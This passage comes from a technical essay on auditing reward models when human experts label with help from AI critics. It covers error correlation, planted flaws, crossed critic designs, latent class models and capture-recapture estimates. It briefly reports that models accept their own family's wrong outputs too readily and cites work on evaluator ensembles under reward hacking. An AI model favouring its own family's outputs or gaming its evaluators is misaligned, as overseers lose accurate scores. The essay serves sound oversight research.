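The rest follows from the formula for joint errors, which adds the overlap expected by chance from two error rates to the overlap due to correlation. Each part accounted for about half of the false agreement here, so a modest fall in correlation could remove only about one percentage point. The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a far larger difference than the one between families.

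The first type of probe lowered false agreement to 9.1%, from 13.3% for the models' yes-or-no answers, after the researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being right more often; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

The table applies this to a reward model that is wrong on 200 of 1,000 pairs. The critics are invented, but the correlations are those that Gorbett and colleagues found with the first type of probe:

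| Critic | Pairs the critic gets wrong | Error correlation | Pairs both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 100 | 0.36 | 63 |
| Other family, equally accurate | 100 | 0.26 | 51 |
| Other family, less accurate | 150 | 0.26 | 67 |
| Same family, more accurate | 50 | 0.36 | 41 |

The less accurate critic from another family shares more of the reward model's mistakes than the critic from the reward model's own family does. It also makes more mistakes on pairs that the reward model gets right, and if the expert accepts those mistakes, the reward model's score falls.

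Hossain and colleagues' tests provide a more extreme case, since the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. If a reward model is wrong on 80 of 1,000 pairs, an equally accurate leading model used as a critic, with a correlation of 0.56, would share about 48 of those mistakes. A small open model that is wrong on 340 pairs would share about 36. The expert would also have to reject about 300 other mistakes by the small model, compared with about 30 by the leading one.

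A model from another developer can still find flaws that a related model misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Separate reviews by the same model shared about 52% of their findings, while reviews by Claude and by models from other developers shared 37–46%. One review by Claude and one by an outside model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

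However, the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. The gain over Claude alone may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

Whether two models share a developer is only a rough guide to how similar they are, which auditors can measure directly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models too readily accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Models from other families were better checkers, but their advantage shrank the more their own solutions resembled those they were checking.

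### Contradictions that expose a shared error

Measuring how often two judges make the same mistake normally requires trusted labels, which auditors are short of. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without labels, that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and show the judges each claim separately. If two judges both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared errors cannot be lower.

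One of their pairs of contradictory claims is that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. Suppose two judges see 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they both accept the true claim too. The consistency floor is then 6%. An auditor could establish it without knowing which number is larger, because one claim in each pair must be false.

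The check misses the other four shared errors because at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is consistent. If both judges do so, the mistake cannot be detected from their verdicts alone, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim were true. Afrin and Shihab (2026) similarly conclude in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that when a panel scores outputs, the scores alone cannot rank errors that every member endorses.

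The share of false agreement that the floor catches depends heavily on the judges. The models' plain answers leaned towards "yes", so they often accepted both claims, and the floor caught 71–98% of their false agreement, depending on the dataset. After the researchers removed most of this bias, it caught 30–78%. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it caught as little as 5% on one dataset. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore remove its contradictions without correcting its mistakes.

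The method is of limited use on reward models that give each response one score. Such a model cannot prefer A to B and also B to A, so comparisons always give a lower bound of zero on its errors, however many it shares with the critic. An auditor would need the model's separate verdicts on two claims that cannot both be true, such as "the file-opening function accepts this path" and "the file-opening function refuses this path". "The function is safe" and "the function is badly written" could both be true, so accepting both would not prove an error.

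Low confidence can help find some of the shared errors that produce no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by the probes' confidence. About 23% of the tenth with the lowest confidence were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. Reviewing that tenth would find more errors than reviewing the same number of claims at random, but it would miss most of the shared errors.

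### How much passes through the expert

In an assisted audit, the expert stands between the critic and the label and rejects some of the critic's mistakes. Suppose that the critic and the reward model are wrong together on 8% of items, and that experts accept the critic's wrong verdict 40% of the time, close to the 35% of cases in which Chanda's physicians gave up a correct answer. Then

$$0.08 \times 0.40 = 0.032$$

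and 3.2% of the labels, or 32 in 1,000, carry the shared error. On their own, these labels would raise the reward model's measured accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

This calculation leaves out flaws the critic missed. Suppose that on another 5% of items, the reward model prefers a flawed response and the critic doesn't point out the flaw. If experts miss 60% of these flaws, their labels repeat the reward model's error on another 3% of items, and the total nearly doubles to 6.2%. Experts working alone would have missed some of the same flaws, so the critic isn't responsible for the whole 6.2%, but the reward model is wrongly scored as correct on these items either way.

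The calculation also assumes that experts accept the mistakes a critic shares with the reward model as readily as the critic's other mistakes. An item that misleads two models may well mislead a person, and if experts accepted 70% of the shared mistakes, the 3.2% would become 5.6%. But people may also catch some errors that are typical of models. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. Such experts could filter out more of the shared mistakes, provided they reach their own view before the critic's verdict influences them.

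No published experiment appears to trace a critic's mistake through an expert's label to the score of a separate reward model. The closest is Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4's score rose when people could see its suggestions while labelling. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this. The majority labels contained 81–87% of the themes GPT-4 suggested across three ways of displaying them, one of which included such a notice, compared with 40% when people worked unaided. But the only human labels the researchers scored each model against were those made unaided or with that model's own suggestions. Scoring Llama against the labels people made with GPT-4's help would more closely match the situation of an auditor using another company's critic.

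Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether people outside the laboratory pick up models' errors. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, partly because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. On 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release, the site's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but the models had no statistically significant effect after Spiro accounted for movement towards the truth. This is weak evidence that errors don't spread, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

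AI assistance may make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a score for readers' shared errors fell from 47.1 without AI to 25.7 with AI help during the task. Average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5%, so the readers had fewer errors to share. But their majority vote also came closer to what independent readers would achieve. The experiment compared the readers only with one another, so their remaining errors could still have matched those of a second AI system. That overlap would inflate a reward model's score.

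An expert's answer can also influence the critic. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model listed all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. An auditor who asks experts to label before seeing the critique should therefore hide their labels from the critic, which may otherwise just confirm them. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, no institution deploying a language model has published even a basic count of the cases of its own that the unaided clinicians got wrong, that the model got wrong, and that both got wrong.

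## Testing assisted experts for errors shared with the reward model

To find out how many of a reward model's mistakes assisted experts repeat, an auditor has to compare the experts' labels with a reference, such as the labels they gave before seeing the critic's advice, independently established answers, or labels made with help from a different critic. If none of these is available, statistical methods can estimate the errors from patterns of agreement, but they rely on assumptions that AI assistance tends to violate.

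### Labelling before and after seeing the critic's advice

The simplest test compares each expert's labels before and after AI assistance. The expert labels a pair of responses without AI, and the software locks that label. The expert then reads the critic's comments and may change the label, giving a reason. The auditor scores the reward model against both the original and the revised labels. If experts change 90 of 1,000 labels, 70 to agree with the reward model and 20 to disagree, the reward model's measured accuracy rises by five points, and the auditor knows which 90 pairs to examine.

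*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this design to study an AI judge of the same name, which scores teaching videos and is built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. In a second round, they saw EduPanel's score and reasoning for each rating, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers altered some of EduPanel's scores as a test. On the 86 combinations of video and quality with unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73.

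However, the answer key for this result came from a researcher who had read EduPanel's comments. Dong and colleagues therefore scored the experts again with keys calculated only from the blind ratings, and the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. The original key may have exaggerated the improvement, but the blind keys probably understate it, because the experts' first-round scores helped to set them. Experts also get no credit under a blind key for correcting a mistake that most of them made. For example, one video put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, but EduPanel caught the error.

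Nobody in the experiment rated the videos a second time without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from taking another look. An auditor can measure this by having experts rate a random share of the pairs again without the critic. The experts also agreed with one another more in the second round, but, as with the crowdworkers studied by Schroeder and colleagues, this may only be because they had all seen the same suggestions.

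Experts also have to give their first label without any AI help. In the study by Kim and colleagues, where scientists judged criticisms of published papers, one scientist noted that they had checked a criticism with Claude Code. If experts use AI for their first label without reporting it, the critic will change fewer labels, and its influence will seem smaller than it is.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, used a check that takes less work. Thirteen judges with backgrounds in elite mathematics competitions graded more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing the judges summaries of possible problems, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict. The rate at which the judges agreed with o4-mini's own grades did not change significantly, and the researchers concluded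 that the summaries had not biased the judges.

This evidence is weaker than a before-and-after comparison on the same proofs, especially because the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty of the problems. The judges also said the summaries made them much better at finding errors. If so, we would expect them to agree with o4-mini more often, at least where its grades reflected the same errors. The check may not have been sensitive enough to detect help or harm from the summaries. The researchers sensibly withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs.

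Comparing labels before and after advice misses any error that the expert makes unaided and the critic fails to correct, because the label doesn't change.

### Planting wrong advice and flawed outputs

Auditors can measure how often experts catch bad advice by deliberately giving them some. A log of changes doesn't show this, because the auditor doesn't know which advice was bad. Dong and colleagues replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original, and analyzed the 26 that passed screening. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't tell them about the altered scores.

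Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the correct ones. The second figure is needed because an expert who distrusted every score would catch every planted error. Experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Where EduPanel's score was planted, they revised 21% of their own ratings, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 of the 312 ratings.

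This is far less over-reliance than the medical experiments found. The experts may have been reluctant to revise anything, since they changed only 17% of their ratings where EduPanel was right. The planted errors may also have been easier to reject because Dong and colleagues excluded any that an expert could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. That made the test fairer to the experts, but it removed the kind of error most likely to get from a critic into the labels, one that people accept because they don't know the subject well enough, like the error about DNA replication.

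An auditor could test for errors that experts share with a reward model by basing some of the planted advice on the reward model's mistakes. On some pairs with a known answer, the critic would argue for the response that the reward model wrongly prefers. On others, where the reward model is right, the critic would argue for the worse response. If experts accepted wrong advice more often when it matched the reward model's mistakes, their labels would be especially likely to hide those mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

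Auditors can also plant flaws in the outputs and count how many the experts find with and without a critic. This measures detection directly, but planted flaws can differ from the ones models produce, as CriticGPT's inserted bugs did. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes errors made by changing only one statement in a scientific paper. In one example, a speed-up of 2.25 times became 2.5 times, although the results still gave 2.25. A reviewer can catch this by comparing two passages, without understanding the research. If a model gets a method wrong, it will probably describe it wrongly throughout, leaving no contradiction to find.

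The result of an audit can depend on which flaws are planted. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every review, so an auditor who planted only those bugs would have concluded that it missed nothing. When spotting the bug required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the field and the model. In all five reviews of a function that estimates rates between known values, the model objected to an assumption about sorting but missed that the estimation method was wrong, and declared the code correct.

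An auditor can avoid some of this problem by using flaws that models made naturally and that experts have already confirmed. The collection by Recchia and colleagues has 222 usable solutions to medical questions, all written by models, and 382 to science questions, for which experts wrote the flawed versions. An auditor could compare how well assisted experts detect model-made and expert-written flaws. However, the collection is public, so newer critics may have been trained on the answers. A set of planted flaws also can't include a kind of mistake that nobody has recognised yet.

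### Using pairs with independently established answers

Some outputs can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Running code can show that it fails, proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof, and later events can settle a forecast. On these outputs, an auditor can count the reward model's mistakes, the experts' mistakes and the mistakes they share. If a random half of the experts work without the critic, the auditor can also see how assistance changes the number of shared mistakes.

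The table gives an invented example with 500 verified pairs and a reward model that is wrong on 100 of them:

| Experts | Pairs the experts get wrong | Reward model's mistakes they repeat | Reward model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 100 | 30 | 72% |
| Assisted | 50 | 40 | 86% |

Assistance halves the experts' mistakes, but the assisted experts repeat more of this reward model's mistakes, and the model's measured accuracy rises above its true accuracy of 80%. The auditor can see this only because the correct answers are known. A sample of this size gives a rough estimate. If experts repeat 40 of 100 mistakes, the underlying rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

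Researchers have run parts of this test. McAleese and colleagues, using programming-contest problems, and Tufano and colleagues, using code reviews, compared assisted and unassisted reviewers on items with known answers. Neither study scored a reward model on the same items, which is necessary to find shared errors. Dekoninck and colleagues couldn't test for shared errors with their proofs because the judges' verdicts were the answer key.

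In mathematics, an auditor can find proofs that contain natural mistakes without having anyone grade them. Dekoninck and colleagues mention a dataset by Zhang and colleagues that includes false statements, each with a proof written by a language model. Every one of those proofs must contain a mistake, so an auditor could count how many of them experts accept with and without AI assistance. Proofs of true statements would still need grading, because they can be wrong too. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as the right final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

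Automatic checks can also miss flaws. If the tests for the file-opening function don't include a path like "/safedir_private/keys.txt", the unsafe version will pass, and an expert and a reward model that both approve it will appear correct. A larger concern is that verified pairs may not resemble the rest of the audit. Developers can train critics and reward models on tasks that software can check, and both may make fewer mistakes on those tasks, so a low rate of shared errors on code is weak evidence of a low rate on medical advice.

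### Crossing critics with reward models

An auditor who suspects that a critic favours reward models from its own family can test this without knowing any right answers. The test needs critics and reward models from two families, X and Y. Some experts label the pairs with X's critic and comparable experts label the same pairs with Y's critic. The auditor then scores both reward models against both sets of labels:

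| | Labels made with X's critic | Labels made with Y's critic |
|---|---|---|
| X's reward model | 86% | 80% |
| Y's reward model | 79% | 81% |

In this invented example, X's reward model scores six points higher with its own family's critic than with Y's, and Y's reward model scores two points higher with its own. The sum, eight points, is called the interaction. It largely removes the effects of two differences unrelated to shared errors. If X's critic led to more accurate labels, both reward models would tend to score higher with it, and if X's reward model were better, it would score higher with both critics.

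When there are only two possible labels, the interaction comes entirely from pairs where the two sets of labels differ and the two reward models also differ. On each of these pairs, either both reward models match their own family's labels or both match the other family's. An interaction of eight points over 1,000 pairs means that they match their own family's labels on 40 more pairs than they match the other family's. If the labels and the reward models both differed on 100 pairs, the split would be 70 to 30, which would rarely happen by chance. A family that has both the better critic and the better reward model will show a small interaction even with no shared errors, but only half a point if each is five points more accurate than its rival.

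No published study appears to have run the full design with experts, critics and reward models. But Schroeder and colleagues have released their annotations, so other researchers could probably score GPT-4 against the labels made with Llama's suggestions, and Llama against the labels made with GPT-4's, without recruiting anyone.

Dong and colleagues unintentionally carried out half of this design. They ran EduPanel with a GPT model as well as with Gemini. Against a consensus of the blind ratings, the two versions were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.85 for Gemini and 0.87 for GPT. Against the key by the researcher who had read the Gemini version's comments, the errors were 0.55 for Gemini and 1.00 for GPT. Some of Gemini's advantage may be deserved, because it had identified real mistakes that the experts missed. But with that key alone, the Gemini version would have seemed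 almost twice as accurate as the GPT version.

Dekoninck and colleagues had models judge both their own proofs and those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged their own proofs correctly about 78% of the time on average, and each other's about 89%. Models that overlook their own mistakes like this would make poor critics of outputs from their own family.

A crossed design can't detect errors that both families share. Suppose models from X and Y share a misconception about 5% of the pairs, and experts accept it from either critic. All four scores then rise by five points, and the interaction stays the same. Since leading models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, a small interaction doesn't show that the labels are sound.

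### Estimating accuracy when no answers are known

Agreement between two graders is sometimes enough for a rough estimate. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of the proofs, and the judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong at the same rate p and their mistakes are independent, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

and p is about 5%. But for most of the project, both judges could see o4-mini's summary of the same proof. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same level of agreement would imply that each judge was wrong about 11% of the time.

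Latent class models extend this idea to more judges and separate missed flaws from false alarms. They treat the right answer as hidden, or latent, and look for the error rates that best explain the observed verdicts. Dawid and Skene described the approach for groups of raters in 1979. Suppose that three judges each call an output flawed or sound. As before, π is the share of flawed outputs, and d and f are detection and false-alarm rates. If the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is given, the share of outputs that all three call flawed is

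$$\pi\,d_1 d_2 d_3 + (1-\pi)\,f_1 f_2 f_3$$

and similar formulas give the other combinations. There are eight possible combinations of verdicts, and their shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven free quantities. The model also has seven unknowns: three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and π. The auditor can solve for all of them, but nothing is left over for estimating whether the judges share errors. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges are enough if they examine two groups with different shares of flawed items, but that calculation also assumes independent errors.

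An invented example shows what happens when two of the three judges do share errors. Half of the outputs are flawed, and each judge is wrong equally often on flawed and sound ones. The reward model's and the assisted expert's errors have a correlation of 0.5, while the blind expert's errors are independent of both:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80% | 87% |
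| Assisted expert | 90% | 99% |
| Blind expert | 80% | 74% |

The statistical model gives the reward model and the assisted expert high accuracy estimates because they agree, and gives the blind expert a lower one for disagreeing with them. The estimates fit the data perfectly, so the auditor would have no warning that they are wrong.

Four judges provide fifteen free quantities, enough to estimate some dependence. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, applied five tests for a bacterial infection to samples from 623 patients. Three of the tests worked in a similar way. A model with independent errors predicted that about 34 patients would test positive on all five, but 41 did. The best model, which allowed the three similar tests to share errors, only just passed the overall checks of fit. Keddie, Baerenbold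 and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

An auditor could use a statistical model that allows the reward model, the critic and the assisted expert to share errors, and treats a blind expert or an executed test as independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes a method of this general kind for language model judges. The auditor still has to decide which errors may be related and how. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that models with different forms of dependence can fit the same data well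 but give different estimates of accuracy.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a more general limit. If language models' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone are consistent with any share of flawed items from zero to 100%. Asking more models or repeating the question doesn't help. Testing the models on items with known answers can narrow this range, and the paper derives bounds that hold however the errors are related.

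Their bounds also work for a reward model's error rate p. Let D be the share of pairs on which the expert's label disagrees with the reward model. Suppose that verified pairs show that experts disagree with at least a share a of the reward model's mistakes, and agree with at least a share b of its correct choices. Then

$$\frac{D+b-1}{b} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{D}{a}$$

In the invented example with 500 verified pairs, the assisted experts disagree with 60 of the reward model's 100 mistakes and agree with 390 of its 400 correct choices, so a is 0.6 and b is 0.975. If the reward model agrees with the experts on 86% of a much larger set of unverified pairs, D is 0.14. Its true accuracy is then between about 77% and 88% if a and b are minimums, or 80% if they are exact. Both results depend on the assumption that experts do equally well on verified and unverified pairs.

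### Estimating how many flaws everyone missed

Capture–recapture comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. In a review, the flaws that the first reviewer finds are the marked animals. If the second reviewer finds 60% of these, the method assumes that the second reviewer finds 60% of all flaws. For reviewers who find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

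$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose there are 100 flaws and two reviewers find 60 each. If they work independently, we would expect them to have 36 flaws in common, and the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36, or 100. They have found 84 different flaws between them, so the auditor correctly concludes that about 16 remain. Now suppose both use the same critic, which points them to the same flaws, and the overlap rises to 50. The estimated total falls to 72. The reviewers have found 70 different flaws, so the auditor would conclude that about 2 remain, when there are actually 30.

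False alarms have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, so researchers overestimate the population. If each reviewer in the example also reports 10 invented flaws that the other doesn't, the estimate for independent reviewers rises from 100 to 136. With the shared critic, the estimate is 98, which is almost right only because two large errors cancel out. Auditors should therefore confirm each flaw before counting it.

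Peer reviews of scientific papers suggest how much a change in overlap could affect the formula's estimate. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between the 2026 and 2027 conferences, the average number of problems per review barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.3, but the average number shared by two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.61 to 1.10. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 85 problems per paper in 2026 and 49 in 2027. Papers are unlikely to have improved that much in a year.

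Two reviews of the same paper raised more of the same problems when a detector flagged both as written or edited by AI than when it flagged neither. This suggests that AI use accounts for some of the rise in overlap, but Gusev did not assign AI to reviewers at random, and overlap also rose between unflagged reviews. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found a similar contrast in cancer research, where language models listed much the same limitations of a study, while experts generally listed different ones.

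Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors. In an AI-assisted audit, the inspectors should search separately and without the critic, or their findings may overlap too much. The method estimates how many flaws the experts missed, but it doesn't show whether the reward model missed the same ones.

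### A minimum protocol

The following protocol combines these tests for an audit of 1,000 pairs. The numbers are suggestions rather than established standards, and no published audit appears to have used the whole set:

| Step | What the auditor gains |
|---|---|
| Lock a blind label for every pair before showing the critic's advice, and log all changes | A list of the labels that changed, and their effect on the reward model's score |
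| Give 150 randomly chosen pairs a second look without the critic | An estimate of how many labels would have changed anyway |
| Mix in 200 verified pairs, with the reward model wrong on half of them | The share of the reward model's mistakes that experts repeat |
| Show planted wrong advice on another 50 verified pairs | The rate at which experts reject bad advice |
| Have a different expert, working without AI, recheck the changed labels and 100 pairs on which the reward model and the assisted label agree | A check on whether changes were corrections, and a search for shared errors among ordinary pairs |
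| When comparing reward models, relabel the pairs with a critic from another family | A test for favouritism towards the critic's own family |

Auditors should leave the verified and planted pairs out of the reward model's final score, because they chose those pairs partly because the reward model got them wrong, and some of the labels reflect advice the auditors knew to be wrong. Experts should not be able to tell these pairs from the others, since people who recognise a test may check more carefully than usual.

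Rechecking agreements is easy to neglect because nothing seems wrong with them. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a similar practice in medicine of retesting only the patients on whom two tests disagree. This biases the results, and newer versions also retest some of the patients on whom the tests agree. Even if an auditor rechecks a sample of 100 agreements and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which would leave up to 26 shared errors among 860 agreements. The second expert may also share the first one's misconception.

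An auditor who can't afford every step should keep the blind labels and the verified pairs. The blind labels show what the critic changed, and the verified pairs are the most direct evidence of whether the assisted experts repeat the reward model's mistakes. If no verified pairs exist in the field, the auditor should spend most of the remaining budget on the unaided recheck and give the experts enough time to investigate each pair.

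## When assisted labels may replace unassisted expert labels

An auditor who tests whether assisted labels can replace unassisted ones by scoring them against the unassisted labels will penalise any improvement. If the unassisted labels are wrong on 20% of pairs, perfect assisted labels will match them only 80% of the time. A second unassisted expert who is also wrong on 20% of pairs, with an error correlation of 0.5, will match them 84% of the time and score higher than the perfect labels.

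Medical researchers face the same problem when a new test may be more accurate than the one doctors rely on. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) points out that an apparent false alarm may be a real case that the old test missed. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect 67.1%, only because the reference is wrong about some patients.

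### Three principles for replacing a standard

In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) compare tests by the decisions they lead to rather than by their accuracy. They recommend studying the cases where the tests disagree and settling them with a "fair umpire". This is a further test that may be imperfect but must not favour either of the two being compared. Consequences, such as how patients fare later or respond to treatment, can also serve as the umpire.

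To see whether blind or assisted labels are more accurate, we need to check only the pairs of responses on which they disagree. Each pair has only two possible labels, so when the blind and assisted labels agree, both are right or both are wrong, and when they differ, exactly one is right. Suppose that on 1,000 pairs the blind labels are wrong 200 times and the assisted labels 100 times, with unrelated errors. The labels would differ on 260 pairs, and a perfect umpire would favor the assisted label on 180 of them and the blind label on the other 80.

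An umpire who is right only 70% of the time, whichever label is correct, would rule about 150 to 110, a smaller margin but still in favor of the better labels. An umpire who consults the same critic as the assisted experts is a greater risk. Suppose this umpire supports the assisted label 95% of the time when that label is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the two sets of labels are equally accurate, each right on 100 of 200 disputed pairs, the umpire will rule 155 to 45 for the assisted labels.

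*Why We Might Not Need to Stress* (Bell, Semsarian and Doust, 2020) applies the principles to a study of 1,896 patients with possible heart disease. The study compared a blood test for troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, with experts' readings of stress-test scans, plus more invasive tests for some patients. Judged against this standard, troponin was too inaccurate to rule out the disease safely. But death rates differed more between patients with high and low troponin than between patients with positive and negative stress tests. The blood test may therefore predict patients' outcomes better than the stress test, even though it failed against the existing standard.

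In the same study, stress-test results helped to predict which patients would have a procedure to restore blood flow, but this was not a fair check because the doctors who decided on the procedure had seen those results. Choosing how to check the labels also partly means choosing what they should measure. Bell and colleagues question whether doctors need to find this condition in most stable patients at all, since the usual procedure doesn't seem to help them.

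Medicine still has no agreed procedure for replacing a reference standard. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, a review by White, Langendam and colleagues published in August 2026, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that addressed the question. Seven were about methods. The other six established a standard for a particular condition, and five of them used a composite standard, which combines several tests by a fixed rule. The review proposes first deciding what the standard is for, then showing that the current one is imperfect, comparing the candidates, and deciding whether a change would improve patient care.

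An auditor could build a composite reference standard from blind labels, executed tests and source documents. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain that a composite avoids incorporation bias by leaving out the test under evaluation, so this one must exclude the reward model's scores.

### Which umpires exist for AI outputs

To choose between blind and assisted labels, an auditor needs an umpire that favours neither. If the auditor also wants to score the reward model, the umpire must not share that model's errors or the critic's. Some kinds of output have much better candidates than others:

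| Output | Possible umpire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Running it on inputs chosen without the critic or the reward model | Tests cover only some behaviour |
| Mathematics | A separately calculated answer, or software that checks formal proofs | Someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the problem |
| Medical advice | Tissue samples, later diagnoses, patients' outcomes | Nobody sees how the patient would have fared with the other advice |
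| Factual claims | Original records, or later events for forecasts | Records can be wrong or ambiguous |
| Long reports | None for the whole, though auditors can check calculations, citations and single claims | Nothing settles whether the report omits something important |

Even for code, two reasonable reference standards can give different answers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that counts an AI-written fix as correct if it passes hidden tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review fixes by models released up to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected fixes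 didn't work or broke other code, but others were just badly written. The tests are the better standard for claims about correctness, while the maintainers' decisions are better for claims about usefulness.

The maintainers' judgments were also inconsistent. When METR showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%. But they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix, so their inconsistency shouldn't favour either. METR told them that the fixes had passed tests, which may have made them more lenient.

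When only people can judge the labels, it is hard to find a judge who is neutral between assisted and unassisted experts. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, lists expert panels among the usual sources of ground truth, and warns that a model can appear accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias. A panel of unassisted physicians is likely to share the unassisted expert's gaps in knowledge. If none of them knows about a rare drug interaction, they will overrule an assisted expert who has correctly flagged it. A panel that uses the AI critic will tend to make the opposite mistake, siding with an assisted expert who is wrong. The best substitute for a neutral judge is probably a specialist in the exact subject who has plenty of time and good reference works but no AI.

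To compare assisted and unassisted labels for code, a developer could train a reward model on each set, use each model to choose among candidate programs, and count how many of the chosen programs work. User ratings would be a less reliable test, because users may like the same long, confident answers that mislead reward models. For pure matters of preference, there is no independent test.

### Why settling only the disagreements misleads

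An auditor might also use the umpire to correct the reward model's score through discrepant analysis, which re-examines only the items on which the reward model and the reference disagree. If the umpire supports the reward model, the auditor changes the reference label. Because the agreements are not re-examined, a correction can only turn a disagreement into an agreement, so the score can never fall.

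As in the agreement formula, let p be the reward model's error rate, q the reference's, and J the share of items both get wrong. A perfect umpire adds the items on which the reward model is right and the reference is wrong, which make up q − J:

$$A_{\text{revised}} = (1-p-q+2J) + (q-J) = (1-p) + J$$

Even a perfect umpire therefore gives the true accuracy plus the rate of shared errors. With a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs and a reference that is wrong on 10%:

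| Shared errors | Score before the correction | Score after | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| 8% | 86% | 88% | 80% |

According to the formulas, the correction moves the score closer to the truth if the reward model repeats fewer than a third of the reference's mistakes, and further from it if the model repeats more. If the model repeats all of them, there is nothing to correct and the score stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues likewise found that discrepant analysis always raises a test's apparent performance but isn't always worse than doing nothing.

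The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which the true disease status is known. A new test and an old one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A perfect test then resolves the nine disagreements, eight of them in the new test's favor. Counting those eight as successes raises the new test's score to 219, or 99.5%. Its true score is 212, or 96.4%, because both tests are wrong about seven of the people they agree on.

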